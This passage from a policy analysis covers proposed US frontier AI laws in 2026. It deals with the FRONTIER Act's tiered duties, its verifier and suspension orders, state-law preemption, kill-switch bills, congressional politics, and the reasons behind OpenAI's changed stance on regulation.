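Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The bill is before two House committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of duties, each of which includes the requirements of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who it covers | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
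| Frontier developer | Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework, undergo an annual audit, register with the government |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Admit a licensed verifier to assess whether safeguards are adequate |

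The spending and revenue figures cover the preceding 36 months. A well-funded company with modest sales could therefore fall into the large tier, even if it would not under California's revenue test.

The verifier would have a harder job than the auditor, who checks whether a company followed its own framework. The verifier would judge whether the framework and safeguards make the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This addresses the complaint that a company can comply with state law by writing a weak framework and following it. But a very useful model could then be allowed to carry more risk than a less useful one, and the verifier would have to estimate the value of benefits that nobody has measured yet.

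If the verifier decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last up to 90 days, and each renewal would need new findings. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first. Each order would have to set out what the developer must do to end it, so in many cases it would work like an order to correct a fault. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

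This is much more protection than Anthropic had in June, when Commerce shut off foreign access to its models with a letter that gave few details. The bill would also make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But it might not prevent another export-control letter. Commerce's stated concern in June was that foreign military intelligence might use the models, and its lawyers could argue that this is a separate ground from catastrophic risk. The bill also would not clearly cover an informal request like the one OpenAI received about GPT-5.6, since a company that agrees to a request hasn't technically been restricted.

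The incident rules would probably cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. The summary lists loss of control as a critical safety incident even if no one is killed or injured, while the state laws set a higher threshold.

The original bill would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The summary says the clause is aimed at laws such as California's SB 53, but "new" could also mean that states keep the obligations they already impose and can't add more. States could still regulate how businesses use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases.

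On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that replaces this clause with what she calls "floor preemption". Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that state laws would survive if they protect people more than the federal law does. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits of AI that helps build new AI. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes, and she might go ahead without him. By early December she hadn't released the full text.

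### The Great American AI Act and other proposals

The same two representatives had released a broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June. It would require large developers to hire a licensed verifier every six months and let CAISI demand extra audits after a serious incident. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. The draft also covers subjects outside frontier safety, such as notice to workers before layoffs caused by AI. A safety group immediately complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

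The draft bill would bar states from creating or enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models for three years. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the draft would leave existing state laws alone, but the Future of Privacy Forum expects it to affect those laws the most. The Forum's reading is more persuasive, because the draft bars states from "continuing in effect" such laws. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the proposed ban.

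Other proposals would give officials, or in one case companies, more direct control over dangerous systems. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes most of them.

| Proposal | Main sponsor | What it would do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Rep. Ted Lieu, Democrat | Let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents |
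| SAFE AI Act | Sen. Mark Warner, Democrat | Create a process led by NIST for testing and verifying models |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Rep. Ro Khanna, Democrat | Prohibit models capable of improving themselves until federal safeguards exist |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sen. Bernie Sanders, independent, and Rep. Greg Casar, Democrat | Bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new agency exists |
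| Kill switch bill | Sen. John Kennedy, Republican | Require a kill switch that companies control |

A shutdown power is easier to write into law than a power to order repairs, because officials don't need to know what is wrong with the model. It is also much blunter, and shutting down a model that hospitals use could harm them. The FRONTIER Act's orders are more flexible, since the secretary could restrict one dangerous use and leave the rest of the product running.

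### Democratic majorities and a Republican president

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In one exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that the results have made safety legislation more likely.

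The majorities aren't large enough to pass a law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, so Democrats would need four Republicans. To override a veto with every member voting, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Those votes could be harder to find if Democrats lose Obernolte's support over Trahan's floor.

The current Congress has little time left. In *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Kennedy said that an AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably also in the weeks after them. Bills that haven't passed by 3 January will expire and have to be reintroduced. Altman has become pessimistic about Congress too. He told Axios in September that he had expected it to act after his 2023 testimony, and that it "appears to be very hard to get Congress to do big things".

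The administration also wants a national standard, but a light one. In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The Federal Trade Commission proposed in July that federal regulation could override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor an agency can cancel state laws this way. Colorado weakened its law before a court had ruled.

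The White House has opposed Republican bills too. In February it wrote to Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's frontier safety bill, which resembled California's law and also covered chatbots used by children. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Despite the White House's opposition to his bill, Fiefia later beat a sitting senator in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%.

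### Explaining the change in the developers' position

If the companies were responding to new evidence of danger, we would expect them to have asked for stricter rules after alarming results and accepted some disadvantage themselves. OpenAI did both. It backed bills it had not supported before Astra, and in September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what Altman and Brockman call "a real competitive cost". Anthropic postponed its next training run. But new evidence of danger doesn't fully explain OpenAI's position, because the company had asked for mandatory tests before both Astra's rating and the break-in. We would also expect a company acting mainly out of fear to ask for a power to block releases, and OpenAI still hasn't.

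Developers who wanted predictability would ask for clear criteria, deadlines and a single rulebook, especially after officials had treated them arbitrarily. The June blueprint fits this explanation very well, and Lehane's July complaint about "an undefined federal process" fits it even better. But a company that wanted only predictability would have no reason to volunteer to disclose more to the organisations its models attack.

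Developers trying to avoid stricter state laws would support moderate ones, oppose harsh ones and ask Congress to limit how strict state laws can be. OpenAI's record since 2024 mostly matches this. It opposed SB 1047, asked for relief from state laws in 2025, and proposed in 2026 that a federal law replace state rules on the same risks. According to The Next Web, OpenAI has said nothing about a Florida proposal for criminal penalties and the power to suspend AI companies. The Next Web also reports that Brockman uses his own money, not OpenAI's, to fund a political group that campaigns against state AI rules.

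OpenAI's endorsement of four California bills is weaker evidence against this explanation than it seems. As Lehane describes them, AB 1405 regulates auditors, AB 1864 regulates makers of synthetic DNA, and SB 813 is about choosing qualified assessors. Only SB 1119 clearly places duties on a company like OpenAI.

The last explanation is that large developers want rules their smaller rivals can't afford. The Next Web argues that a well-funded laboratory already does everything on OpenAI's September list, while a smaller company would have to build a department to do it. If compliance cost $10 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $10 billion and 10% for one earning $100 million. But a company with this motive should want the rules to cover as many small companies as possible, and OpenAI has asked for exemptions for startups and researchers far from the frontier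 and no special restrictions on open models. The FRONTIER Act's most expensive duties would also fall only on the largest companies. Any advantage would come later, when a rival grew just large enough to be covered, which was Khan's concern about the June blueprint. That advantage seems more like a welcome side effect than the reason for OpenAI's change.

OpenAI may also have changed its position to suit the party in power. Altman supported licensing under a Democratic president and rejected approvals under a Republican one. But this doesn't explain well why the company called for mandatory rules in September, two months before the Democrats' victory, when Trump still opposed such rules.

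OpenAI probably had several of these motives. Most of what it asked for in June probably came from wanting predictability and a single national rulebook, while most of what it added by September was probably a response to new evidence of danger. OpenAI's response to Trahan's revised bill will be a good indication of how much the company still cares about avoiding state law, because the bill includes the audits OpenAI said it supported but would let California pass something stricter.
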